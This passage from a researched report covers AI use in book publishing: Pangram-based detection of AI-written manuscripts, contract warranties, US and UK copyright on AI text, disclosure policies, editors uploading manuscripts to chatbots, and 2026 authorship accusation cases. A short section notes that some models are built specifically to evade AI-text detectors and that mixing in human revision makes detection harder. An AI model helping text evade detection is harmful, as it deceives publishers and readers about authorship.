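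The same caution can protect a publisher's sales. Simon and Schuster bought *Daggermouth*, a self-published dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe that became a regular bestseller. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, ran it through Pangram for a research paper, and The Atlantic reported that it had hallmarks of AI use. Wolfe denies the allegations. Simon and Schuster stands by her and says nobody should judge an author's work using tools that produce false positives. Chakrabarty asked why the company would drop a book that was already successful. The company's argument may be sincere, but dropping *Daggermouth* would cost far more than withdrawing *Shy Girl*, which had sold few copies in Britain. Agents and editors told the Journal that AI use is especially common in self-published books, so publishers have more reason to test those books before buying them.

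### Whether publishers can still detect AI text

Some people in the trade predict that publishers will soon be unable to detect AI-written manuscripts. Bernoff expects detectors to improve but never catch up with AI models, because AI developers will remove the telltale signs from new models and build some models specifically to evade detection. He says detectors generally measure how predictable a text is, but Pangram works differently, and its developers can retrain it when new models appear.

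Pangram's near-perfect results on fiction in Epoch AI's test don't support the prediction for ordinary chatbot prose. But specially trained models can already get past detectors, and writers who mix AI sentences with their own, or heavily revise the AI's, are harder to catch than those who paste in whole chapters. The prediction could be right for people who work to hide their AI use.

Before *Shy Girl* went on sale, McGlinchey and Barclay (2024) had trained programs to distinguish short samples of human and machine-written fiction. Pangram did well on reworded novel excerpts in the Chicago study of 2025, the year Wildfire bought the book, and McIlroy got his result overnight. Hachette could have had the same warning before it signed the contract, but it had no procedure for testing the manuscript and deciding what to do with the result.

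Testing a book just before making an offer would avoid much of the volume problem, because a publisher offers on very few of the manuscripts it receives. If a house tested 500 human-written novels a year at that point, it would wrongly flag about one every twenty years at Pangram's claimed false positive rate of one in 10,000. If the true rate were 1.8%, roughly the highest compatible with Epoch AI's result, and applied to whole novels, the house would wrongly flag nine a year. Rejecting those nine automatically would be a serious injustice, but an editor could find time to talk to each writer first.

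## What book contracts and disclosure rules say about AI

A publisher that doesn't test manuscripts for AI relies mainly on the author's word, which the book contract turns into a binding promise. Many contracts still don't mention AI, leaving publishers to rely on older clauses written to deal with plagiarism, libel and ownership disputes.

### The promises in a book contract

An author usually keeps the copyright in a novel and gives the publisher an exclusive licence to sell it. In the contract's warranties, she promises that she is the sole author, that the work is original, that nobody else holds the same rights, and that the book doesn't libel anyone or infringe anyone's copyright. Hannah Bowman, an agent who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, said that writers generally also promise that their work "can be copyrighted" (Arnold-Ratliff, 2025, *The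 Writer in the Machine*).

An indemnity makes the author pay if a warranty turns out to be false. If another novelist sues over copied chapters, for example, the author may have to cover the publisher's legal fees and any settlement. Some indemnities apply only to claims by outsiders, while others cover any loss the false warranty causes.

An acceptance clause also usually lets the publisher reject a manuscript it finds unsatisfactory before publication. Depending on the contract, the author then keeps what she has been paid, returns it, or returns it only if she sells the book elsewhere. A breach of warranty is normally worse for her, because the publisher can end the agreement and demand the advance back. An author with a $30,000 advance, payable in thirds on signing, acceptance and publication, could owe $20,000 if the publisher cancelled just before the book came out.

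A warranty doesn't normally depend on fault. An author who promises that every sentence is hers breaks that promise if it is untrue, even if she believed it, unless the contract limits the promise to what she knew.

### Why "original" can rule out AI text

According to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, published a month after the cancellation, "original" has the same meaning in a book contract as in copyright law, where it refers to work by a human author. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, "not copied", which a chatbot's chapter could meet because its sentences may not match any earlier book. Under the Guild's reading, more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI-generated text could entitle the publisher to terminate the contract. The Guild thinks that an entirely AI-generated plot, or characters taken wholesale from a chatbot, might also break the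 warranty of originality.

An author's lawyer could answer that the clause predates chatbots and was aimed at plagiarists. Courts often resolve real ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it, usually the publisher. No court seems to have ruled on whether AI text breaks a book contract's promise of originality, so the Guild's reading is plausible but untested. A publisher would have a stronger case under a promise that the work can be copyrighted, because American law is much clearer about copyright in AI text.

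### What US copyright law protects

The US Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", and the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, accepts only human authors. Under the test in the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), AI output can be protected only if a person determined enough of the work's expressive elements. A person can do this by changing or arranging the output creatively, or by supplying their own text that remains perceptible in it. Writing prompts alone is not enough because, according to the law firm Reed Smith, the Office thinks prompts give the user too little control over the output.

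Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged the requirement for a human author. He applied to register a picture that he said the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025 that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal and gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026).

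The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place, but it isn't a ruling by the Supreme Court. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the justices could still consider human authorship in a later case. Thaler's claim was also unusually simple because he named the machine as the author, so it offers little guidance on a novelist who invents the plot, writes some chapters and rewrites others with a chatbot.

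### A novel that is partly AI-generated

AI passages don't cost a novel its copyright. The protection covers the human contribution and leaves gaps elsewhere. Consider an 80,000-word novel that an author made in three ways:

| Part of the novel | Words | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters she wrote herself | 56,000 | Protected |
| Chapters she drafted and a chatbot reworded | 16,000 | Protected where her own expression is still perceptible |
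| Chapters a chatbot wrote from her prompts | 8,000 | Unprotected, except for creative changes she made afterwards |

The author also has a copyright in how she selected and arranged the material. She can license only what she owns, so the publisher gets exclusive rights to the chapters she wrote, to whatever remains of her drafts in the reworded chapters, and to the arrangement. Those rights are enough to stop a pirate from selling the whole book. But if a rival reprinted only the 8,000 prompted words, neither she nor the publisher could use copyright to stop it.

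The publisher would have the most trouble in court with the reworded chapters. To win a case over one of them, it would need the author's draft to show which expression was hers. Having invented the events would not be enough, because copyright protects how a writer expresses a story, not the bare idea.

A publisher buying a new novel pays largely for the exclusive right to sell it, which it can't get if nobody owns the text. Publishers do make money from Jane Austen's novels, which nobody owns, but they compete with one another to sell them and pay no advance. A publisher also has to know what is in a book when registering the copyright, because the Copyright Office expects applicants to identify AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim.

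### British law

In Britain, someone might own the copyright in the 8,000 prompted words. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. With a chatbot, this will usually be whoever entered the prompts, according to *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, an analysis by the London law firm RPC.

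Few people have relied on the provision, and a legal commentary on Mondaq describes its meaning as uncertain. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 18 March, the day before Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the government would prefer to end the provision's protection for works generated wholly by computer, which would require Parliament to change the law.

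### Who would bear the risk in Ballard's case

Ballard's contract is not public. She signed it with Hachette UK, so English law probably governs it. If she gave the usual warranties, her account of the editing would explain how the AI text got into the novel but would not release her from them. Hachette could stop selling the book and perhaps reclaim its advance. Neither side has disclosed how much Hachette paid or whether it asked for the money back.

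The indemnity probably matters less, since no outsider is known to have sued Hachette over the text. The company would have its own losses from editing, design and any printing, and it could try to recover them from Ballard. But she couldn't afford a professional editor, so suing her is unlikely to be worthwhile.

Ballard would then have to recover her losses from the acquaintance. A written agreement banning AI would make that much easier. Without one, she would have to argue that an editor who agrees to work on a novel implicitly promises not to have a chatbot do the work. Even if she won, the acquaintance might not be able to afford to compensate her for a lost book deal.

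Under British copyright law, if the editor ran chapters through a chatbot, the editor might count as the person who made the arrangements for any wholly computer-generated passages, and so own them. Ballard would then have needed the editor's permission to license those passages to Hachette. An editor who rewrote large parts by hand could raise a similar problem, because new wording can carry its own copyright and cast doubt on a promise of sole authorship.

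In the United States, Hachette's rights would have depended on how much of Ballard's own prose survived. If Pangram's 78% estimate was correct and the flagged text kept little of her wording, Hachette's clearest rights would have covered only about a fifth of the sentences and the arrangement of the whole book. Those rights would have covered much more if her draft remained visible throughout.

By January 2026 Ballard was writing publicly that her editor might have used AI, so whatever she knew when she signed, she had reason by then to warn Hachette. It isn't known whether she did. An agent might have helped by asking for a warranty limited to her own knowledge, a cap on the indemnity, or time to answer an allegation before the publisher could terminate the contract.

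### What publishers ask of authors

Hachette's American company, Hachette Book Group, has an *Author AI FAQ* (2025) that dates from November 2023. The version on its website was last updated on 20 March 2025, a year before the cancellation. Authors must submit work that is "original to them, and not generated by AI technology". They must also give their editor a summary of any AI used in creating the text by the time they deliver it. Hachette said its new contracts would include this requirement and cited the Copyright Office's position as the reason.

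An annex lists uses of AI that don't need disclosure: brainstorming characters and titles, doing research, and using the spelling, grammar and style tools in Microsoft Word or similar programs. This is more permissive than the Authors Guild's advice to disclose any AI-generated characters or plot, although Hachette tells authors to check the ideas and write the text themselves. The annex also leaves some doubt about editing. Correcting a comma in Word is clearly allowed, but word processors now include assistants that can rewrite whole paragraphs. The edit Ballard describes changed much of the wording, which goes well beyond correction, so an author who knew about such an edit would have had to report it.

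Hachette distinguishes "operational" from "creative" uses of AI in its own work. Operational uses help it produce and sell books, for instance by checking spelling, suggesting keywords or preparing pronunciation guides for audiobook narrators. Creative uses replace the work of an author, designer, illustrator or translator, and Hachette says it will avoid them or get consent first. Hachette UK makes the same distinction and says it opposes "machine creativity".

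The American list of possible operational uses includes identifying AI-generated submissions. Hachette had therefore approved the idea of screening manuscripts with software a year before it withdrew *Shy Girl*. Its chief executive nevertheless said in June 2026 that the company had no systematic way to check. RealClearBooks' *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses Hachette of inconsistency for negotiating with the firm Alighieria over AI editing tools. Alighieria's co-founder confirmed only that the two companies were in contact. Hachette's published policy already permits error checking, so an AI editing tool would contradict the policy only if the tool began writing prose.

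According to Publishers Weekly, Penguin Random House requires "original" work in its contracts but leaves limits on AI use to talks between editors and authors. The company's British arm, Penguin (2024), published three principles: to champion human creativity, defend intellectual property and innovate responsibly. It promised that people would shape every book from beginning to end, but set no rule for authors. Relying on talks lets an editor adapt the limits to a particular book, such as a novel with a chatbot as a character. But if author and editor later disagree, they may have no written record of what they agreed.

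By mid-2025, some publishers had gone further and required authors to warrant that they hadn't used AI in producing the work, Bowman said. Such a warranty avoids disputes over what "original" means, but taken literally it would cover using a grammar checker or doing research with a chatbot, so an author might break the contract without using AI to write any of the text. An executive at one of the Big Five told The Wall Street Journal, in the report reprinted by To Vima, that they had decided against adding contract language about AI because the technology was changing so fast. That avoids definitions that become outdated, but both sides must then rely on the word "original", whose meaning is untested.

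One of the Authors Guild's model clauses requires an author to disclose any AI-generated text and keep it below a limit that the parties choose, either a trivial amount or 5%. In an 80,000-word novel, 5% is 4,000 words, so the prompted chapters in the example above would exceed that limit on their own. The clause does not specify how to measure the share, and a detector score would be a poor measure so close to a limit.

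The publisher, in turn, promises not to use AI to edit the manuscript beyond basic spelling and grammar checks. Without that promise, a publisher could put AI text into a novel whose author had guaranteed it contained none. Clare Mao, an agent at Sanford J. Greenburger Associates, told Arnold-Ratliff that she tries to ban AI from the editing, design and marketing of her clients' books but sometimes fails.

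The Guild introduced its first clauses on AI narration, translation and cover art in 2023. It last changed the model-clause page on 8 May 2026, seven weeks after the cancellation, and updated its *AI Best Practices for Authors* three days later. These texts are binding only when a publisher and an author put them in a contract.

### Amazon's private disclosure

Authors who self-publish through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) must tell Amazon about any AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish or republish a book. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* define material created by an AI tool as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors don't have to report AI-assisted material, which they created themselves and then used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve".

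The classification therefore depends on whether the writer or the AI produced the first draft. A writer who generates a chapter with AI must report it even if she then replaces nearly every sentence by hand, but she may not have to report a chapter she drafted herself and let a chatbot polish until little of her wording remained. Pangram would probably label the polished chapter AI-generated. If Ballard sold the first edition through KDP and her account is true, she arguably had nothing to report, even if she had known about the AI edit.

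Amazon's guidelines don't mention showing the answer to buyers. Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, a guide by a company that sells AI writing software, states that the product page carries no AI label. Amazon says it enforces its rules with automated systems and human reviewers, and it can ask for more information or remove a book. But an author who lies about using AI may never hear from Amazon about it. The romance writer Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, openly advises other authors not to disclose their AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

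Amazon did not tighten this rule after *Shy Girl*, although a newsletter for self-publishers claimed it did. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current page with 94 archived copies and found that the wording had not changed since 20 September 2023. In September 2026, Amazon instead limited each account to two new titles per format per week. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) described this as a measure against the flood of AI-generated books, but the limit would not affect someone who writes one novel a month with a chatbot.

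The rules differ most over a chatbot that rewords an author's own draft:

| Use of AI | Hachette Book Group | Authors Guild model clause | Amazon KDP | No-AI warranty, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure | Breach |
| Correcting grammar | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure | Breach |
| Rewording the author's draft | Disclose to editor | Probably disclose, within the limit | Probably no disclosure | Breach |
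| Writing prose from a prompt | Disclose, and probably a breach | Disclose, within the limit | Report to Amazon | Breach |

### A cover that two contracts should have prevented

An explicit ban on AI can fail too. In November 2026 Tor, a science fiction and fantasy publisher owned by Macmillan, withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* by Ilona Andrews, the pen name of a married couple. According to Andrews (2026), in *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover*, the couple's contract and Tor's contracts with artists all had no-AI clauses. Tor said it had learned that generative AI had been used in the artwork without its knowledge or the couple's. Neither Tor nor Andrews named the artist or gave the artist's account.

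Tor's art department had received a preliminary sketch, which looked normal to Andrews. Readers questioned the cover after its release, and two artists' Instagram comments alerted the authors to the problem. The authors asked Tor for proof that a person had made the image. Tor then dropped the design, took full responsibility and promised stricter reviews. The authors now plan to request project files for everything they commission. These layered files show how an artist built up an image.

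Once the facts came out, the clauses meant that nobody had to argue about whether AI art counted as "original", and Tor could drop the cover without blaming the authors. But the clauses could not stop someone from using AI or help Tor detect it. The authors had already learned the limits of such promises that year. They had signed with a video drama company that agreed to use human writers and actors, then found out how much AI it used in other productions and began negotiating to leave the deal.

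Tor had faced complaints about two earlier covers. Locus' *Tor AI Controversy* (2023) reports that in 2022 Tor licensed a stock image for Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise* that appeared to be AI-generated. The cover of *Gothikana*, published by a Tor imprint in January 2024, used two Adobe Stock images with "Generative AI" in their titles. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that a TikTok reviewer identified the images. In that case the supplier had disclosed the AI use, but the publisher missed or ignored the label.

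### Whether readers should be told

Under all the book rules above, the information goes to a publisher or retailer. The Authors Guild has urged publishers since 2023 to identify books that contain a lot of AI-generated text, and it argues that readers feel cheated when they find out afterwards. Readers can't tell before buying a novel whether it contains such text, and a short sample may not reveal it. Cindy Spiegel, co-chief executive of the independent house Spiegel & Grau, told the Journal that she might publish an exceptional AI-generated work if it had a clear disclaimer.

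A compulsory label would be easy to get wrong, however. A single label such as "AI" would apply both to a novelist who used AI to check her grammar and to someone who generated a whole book, and many readers would avoid both. Honest authors would lose sales to those who lied, and buyers might wrongly assume that any book without a label was written without AI. Regulators who relied on detectors to catch the liars would also accuse some authors who had told the truth.

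A more specific label could solve the first of these problems. The small book website MyBibliotheca introduced one in November 2026 for authors who list books or offer advance copies there. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) says these authors must disclose whether they used AI for the cover, writing, editing, brainstorming, translation or narration. Readers can see the answers, but the site warns that it doesn't verify them.

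Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* reports that the British government prefers labelling standards developed by industry to immediate legislation. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. It also covers voluntary marks for books written by people.

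Requiring authors to disclose AI use to their publishers is easier to justify than requiring a label for readers, because a publisher needs the information to know what rights it is buying and can ask for drafts. Readers have a good claim to know when a machine wrote much of the prose, but little use for a warning about spelling software, so a label limited to AI-generated prose would serve them better than a general one. The label would still depend on what the author knew, and if Ballard's account is true, she would have left it off in good faith.

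## Agents' complaint that editors put manuscripts into ChatGPT

Publishers expect authors to be open about using AI, but in spring 2026 literary agents began asking publicly how publishers' own staff were using it. In April, a few weeks after Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, The Bookseller reported that some editors were uploading unpublished manuscripts to ChatGPT and similar services to get plot summaries and market comparisons. Gordon Wise, an agent at Curtis Brown in London, made the charge, and the writer Bruce Barcott quoted him at length in his newsletter, AI Humanist. Wise said it was irresponsible for editors to "read" books quickly in this way, because it handed an author's property to a third party. He had concluded from conversations around the London Book Fair in March that it "seems to have become a widely adopted practice".

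Wise also said that publishers, agents and authors should all want to protect human creativity while accepting that AI can be useful if people use it responsibly.

### How common the practice is

Nobody seems to have counted the uploads. Wise was repeating what people had told him, and he names no editor or publisher in his quoted remarks. Friedman, in *Editors and publishers using AI for manuscript summaries*, reported the same thing but wrote only that "some editors" did it. Her account also came from conversations at the London Book Fair, so both accounts may come from the same few people. Barcott wrote that editors were "routinely" feeding entire manuscripts into chatbots, but he cited only The Bookseller's report as evidence.

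More testimony came in October, when the technology magazine WIRED interviewed more than two dozen publishing workers, all anonymously. According to Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report, one source said that several editors at HarperCollins, a Big Five house, had asked to put entire novels into an "open-loop" AI tool, presumably one outside the company's control. The company's lawyers refused. These editors wanted to do what Wise described, but it is unclear whether any of them did so anyway.

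Industry survey data suggest a rough upper limit on how many editors upload manuscripts. The Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade association, and BookNet Canada gathered 771 responses in the summer of 2026. BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents said their organization used AI, up from 48% a year earlier, but only 38% used it individually. If editors resemble the other respondents, fewer than half use AI, and fewer still upload whole manuscripts. But the survey also covered librarians and booksellers, left out Britain, where Wise works, and relied on self-reports. Publishers could get a better figure from the records of company AI accounts, though these would miss anything an editor did on a personal account.

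### The Authors Guild's response

The Authors Guild (2026) responded on 16 April. It called on publishers to get authors' written permission and enforce strict policies with their staff, and it offered a clause for book contracts. In the first version of the clause, the publisher promised not to use AI for any editing beyond basic spelling and grammar checks. The publisher also guaranteed that AI had not created any of its proposed changes to the text or art.

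Six days later the Authors Guild replaced this with two softer clauses, which publishers may find easier to sign. They only forbid a publisher to "substantially edit" a manuscript with AI. They also drop the guarantee about proposed changes and allow uploads if another part of the contract permits them. An editor who had a chatbot rewrite one awkward paragraph would have broken the first version but perhaps not the second.

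In *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract*, Friedman had not yet heard of anyone getting such language into a contract. By October one agent told WIRED that their agency's contracts now barred anyone from running the material through a language model. Clare Alexander, of the London agency Aitken Alexander, told The Bookseller that agencies' rights teams were struggling to agree on robust wording. Friedman doubts that a clause would restrain anyone, because a publisher can't easily find out what each employee does with a tool that is free to everyone.

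### What happens to an uploaded manuscript

When an editor uploads a novel to a chatbot, a copy goes to the provider's servers, and the model processes it together with the editor's question. This doesn't change the model, so the manuscript could affect answers to other users only if the provider later used it for training. The Authors Guild says all the common chatbots let users opt out of such training in their settings. A provider can still store a file without training on it.

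When an editor uses a personal account, the author's protection therefore depends on whether the editor has changed a setting that neither the author nor the publisher can see. A publisher that buys accounts for its staff can choose the settings itself and negotiate storage terms. The Guild still tells publishers to make sure their own systems are "sandboxed", meaning closed off so that manuscripts can't become training material.

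Barcott thinks the risk is much greater. He writes that anyone who puts a novel into a chatbot has "effectively published" it, and he doesn't trust the opt-outs because technology companies have broken promises about privacy before. He cites researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia who got ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to reproduce 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books, including unbroken passages of about 450 words. But those were well-known published books, such as *Gilead* and *Life of Pi*, that the models had trained on. The experiment is a good reason to keep manuscripts out of training data, although it doesn't show that every upload ends up there. Barcott gives no example of a manuscript leaking this way.

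### Confidentiality, copyright, personal data and judgment

Agents send out unpublished novels in confidence, and an editor who uploads one to ChatGPT breaks that confidence even if nothing leaks. Some academic publishers have written rules about this. Elsevier's policy for book editors, *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the editing process*, requires them to treat all authors' work as confidential and forbids uploading any part of it to a generative AI tool. A closed company system would address most of this complaint, since the text would stay under the publisher's control.

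Copyright is less clear. Uploading a book makes a copy of it, and the Guild says that doing so without permission "may" infringe the author's rights, while Barcott says these editors are breaking the law. The answer could depend on whether the author has signed a contract. According to Friedman, Publishers Marketplace reported in 2024 that Penguin Random House had added a clause letting it use an author's work with AI tools in its normal operations, provided it did not generate new books in the same style. An author who signed that has probably agreed to an AI summary. But the uploads Wise described seem to have been mostly of novels still on submission, since editors wanted to get through books quickly, and those authors had not yet signed a contract.

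Data protection law covers personal information, whoever owns the text. UCL Press, a university publisher in London, tells editors and reviewers not to upload proposals or manuscripts, partly because these may contain email addresses and biographies. A memoir can also describe other people's illnesses, affairs and crimes, and the author can give permission only for her own details.

A chatbot's summary of a novel can be inaccurate or unhelpful even if the editor has permission to use one and the system is secure. A summary describes the plot but leaves out the prose, where readers found most of their evidence against *Shy Girl*. An editor who had read only a summary of that book would have learned about the cage, the debts and the fur, but would not have seen the smoke metaphors. If editors rely on summaries, publishers will be worse at noticing AI-generated text at a time when they are asking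 authors to avoid it.

### The case for letting staff use AI

Few editors have time to read everything agents send them. One worker told WIRED that layoffs had cut large teams to five or six people who were handling two or three times as many books. Without a summary, many submissions would realistically get a ten-minute skim or a rejection after the first page. A summary might help a novel with a slow opening. Friedman adds that people in sales, marketing and publicity can't read every book they have to promote. She expects big publishers to build their own closed systems and thinks this would do more than a ban to keep staff off consumer chatbots. A commenter on The Bookseller's report found it "inconceivable" that nobody in publishing would upload manuscripts to save work, but said that didn't make the practice legitimate.

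Publishers had been encouraging some AI use for at least a year. In The Bookseller's 2025 survey of people in the trade, 22% said their employer "very much encouraged" them to use generative AI, and 68% said their company had a policy on it, though a policy could forbid its use as well as allow it. The magazine's headline on the results quoted two views of AI, "incredibly useful" and "hallucinatory and racist".

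*KI im Buchmarkt 2026*, a German analysis of the BISG survey, reports that management drives the adoption of AI in 61% of organizations with more than 100 staff, and teams in only 10% (Peters, 2026). Individual use fell from 46% to 38% in the same year that use by organizations rose, although different people may have answered the two surveys. Of professional users, 72% told BISG that AI had made them more efficient, but these were people who had kept using it, and they were judging their own speed rather than the quality of their work.

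### What staff and authors told WIRED

WIRED's first October report covered three of the Big Five, and a second, on 28 October, added Macmillan. The employees were anonymous, and the companies' replies were brief:

| Publisher | What employees described | What the company told WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Licences for Claude, ChatGPT and the marketing tool Jasper; dozens of staff recruited as "AI Champions" to find uses for AI | No response |
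| Simon and Schuster | An OpenAI workshop that recommended ChatGPT for emails to agents; a $10,000 prize in 2024 for the best use of AI | Staff may use a few approved tools but don't have to; the company bans all others |
| Hachette | A belief that some editors write rejection letters with AI | It supports operational uses but opposes creative ones, including communicating with authors and partners |
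| Macmillan | A party in 2024 for a chatbot called NOA, which the company later phased out; attempts to bring in Google's Gemini | Its leaders have not told staff to use Gemini for any part of the publishing process |

Staff at Simon and Schuster also collected signatures against Skan AI, software that analyzes how employees work, because they feared the company would use it to monitor and then replace them. The chief executive, Greg Greeley, replied on 6 October that the company had explored the product but had not decided to use it. Authors had raised a similar fear in an open letter to publishers in June 2025. NPR's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) reports that a supporter of the letter worried publishers would replace editorial staff with AI or generate their own books. NPR asked all five companies for comment, and only Simon and Schuster answered before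 the deadline. It said it was protecting authors' intellectual property but didn't address the concern about staff.

Agents suspected that AI had written the rejection letters editors sent them, and employees at three publishers told WIRED they believed the agents were right. Such letters are short and formulaic, which makes them even harder to judge by style than a novel. If Hachette employees are right about the letters, some of the company's editors have broken its own rule on communicating with partners.

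In the second report, one bestselling novelist said that the publisher's marketing copy contained invented quotations from their book, and that the publisher "gaslit" them when they raised it, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. Other authors suspected AI because some revisions to their books didn't entirely make sense. The first complaint is stronger because an author can check a quotation against the novel, although a careless person can misquote a book too. Human editors also suggest confusing revisions. The A.V. Club's summary doesn't mention any AI-written revision that reached print.

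### Whether publishers apply a double standard

*Dynamics of power* (2026), an essay on a British website about publishing degrees, asks why authors must prove that a person wrote their books while publishers embrace AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same contrast. One author complained to WIRED that publishers collect copyright settlements from AI companies and then use AI for their own work, "feeding at both sides of the trough". A publisher can consistently object to AI companies taking books without permission and still pay for their software, but staff who give those companies an author's manuscript without asking are much harder to defend.

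Publishers can reply that using AI to read a manuscript is different from using it to write one. People who buy a novel are paying for its sentences, and an editor's summary never appears in it. The summary also doesn't carry the financial risk of AI assistance in the manuscript itself. Friedman told Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents are trying to work out how much AI assistance would make a manuscript likely to lose more than it earns.

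This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a private summary is as bad as an AI-generated chapter. But the same reasoning should apply to authors, and some of the agents in The Wall Street Journal's report refuse writers who use AI even for research. A novelist who asks a chatbot to summarize a history of shipbuilding is doing what the editor does, except that the history is probably already published.

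The reply also doesn't cover text that a publisher's staff generate with AI, which can reach readers as back-cover copy or as revisions an author accepts. If an editor at a publishing house rewrote a chapter with a chatbot and didn't say so, the author would be in the position Ballard says she was in. Hachette requires its authors to report the AI they use in creating a text. Emma Dries, the agent who complained about having to police writers, wants publishers to be equally clear about "what is being used and when".

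## Later accusations against books, May to November 2026

Hachette's withdrawal of *Shy Girl* in March 2026 was the first of several such cases that year. Between May and November, a nonfiction book, a prize-winning short story and four more novels faced accusations of AI use. Three of the novels lost publishing deals, but the fourth, a bestseller, kept its publisher.

### Invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*

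In May, The New York Times found AI-invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, according to the Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. An imprint of the American publisher BenBella Books had published the book, a nonfiction work about AI's effect on reality. It attributed some of the doubtful quotations to Lisa Feldman Barrett, a professor at Northeastern University, according to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). A chatbot asked for an expert's view can write a plausible sentence and attach a real name to it, because it predicts likely text and doesn't necessarily look anything up.

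This evidence was firmer than anything critics had against *Shy Girl*, because a reporter can ask Barrett whether she said the words attributed to her. But a false quotation reveals little about who wrote the prose around it. Rosenbaum had mentioned his use of language models in the acknowledgments, so the complaint was more about carelessness than concealment. He told the Times that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He took "full responsibility" for the errors and said he was working to correct them in future editions.

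### A winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize names a winner for each region of the Commonwealth, and the British literary magazine Granta publishes the winning stories. In May, Granta published "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner. According to *Stylometric Summer?* (anotherpanacea, 2026), Nabeel Qureshi had by the evening of publication posted a Pangram report that labeled the story 100% AI-generated with high confidence. The software had flagged all twelve 400-word sections.

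A uniform result over nearly 5,000 words is better evidence than a flag on a single page, but it doesn't count as twelve separate confirmations. Gizmodo's *The Scandal Over a Supposedly AI-Written, Award-Winning Short Story Is Troubling* found nothing close to proof and called AI detectors extremely fallible. Some are, but Pangram flagged none of the human fiction in Epoch AI's test.

Some people suspected that Nazir did not exist. The Verge (2026) reported that Kevin Jared Hosein, an earlier winner of the prize, confirmed that Nazir is real and shared messages the two had exchanged about the suspicions. Nazir did not respond to the site's request for comment. He had published a poetry collection in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so someone could run his older work through Pangram to see whether the software flags his style. Prose would be a better test, because Pangram wrongly flags poems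 much more often than stories.

Sigrid Rausing, Granta's publisher, said the judges might have given a prize to "AI plagiarism", but added that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". Critics also accused one judge of using AI for the short text introducing the story as a winner, and Pangram assessed the text as "AI-assisted", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Pangram's label can apply even when AI only corrected the grammar.

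### Simon and Schuster keeps *Daggermouth*

H. M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth* was a much bigger book than *Shy Girl*. Holloway calls it the highest-profile self-published bestseller of the past year, and it had earned Wolfe a seven-figure, two-book deal with Simon and Schuster. In July, The Atlantic reported that the novel contained "substantial AI text" (quoted in Katsha, 2026, *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*). The magazine relied on Chakrabarty's Pangram results.

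Wolfe denied using AI. In a statement her lawyer sent to The Atlantic, she said she had spoken out against generative AI and didn't believe it belonged in the writing process. Simon and Schuster stood by her, citing false positives from AI detectors.

Many of Wolfe's readers defended her too. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) collected their TikTok videos. One reader told followers to buy the book and ignore "this nonsensical buffoonery", another called the accusations unfounded, and a third attacked the study for using Pangram. Their support isn't evidence of who wrote *Daggermouth*, but it gave the publisher more to lose by dropping the book, since that would have angered the people who were buying it. With *Shy Girl*, the loudest readers had wanted the book withdrawn.

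### Jerry Falade's lost deal

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian writer in his twenties, is studying for a doctorate in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. His first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, is about Femi Johnson, a man from Lagos who moves to Houston and becomes involved with a drug cartel, according to Arts Lounge NYC (2026). Marc Gerald of the agency Europa Content read it in June and told The Bookseller that he found it "stunningly good". Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won the American rights in an auction against thirteen other publishers and planned to release the book in 2028. British publishers had made several six-figure bids, according to *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (Taiwo, 2026).

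Reports of the price differ. Arts Lounge NYC gives $2.4 million for two books, and *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions* (Bransford, 2026) cites $2.5 million from the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. Some reports went as high as $4 million, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

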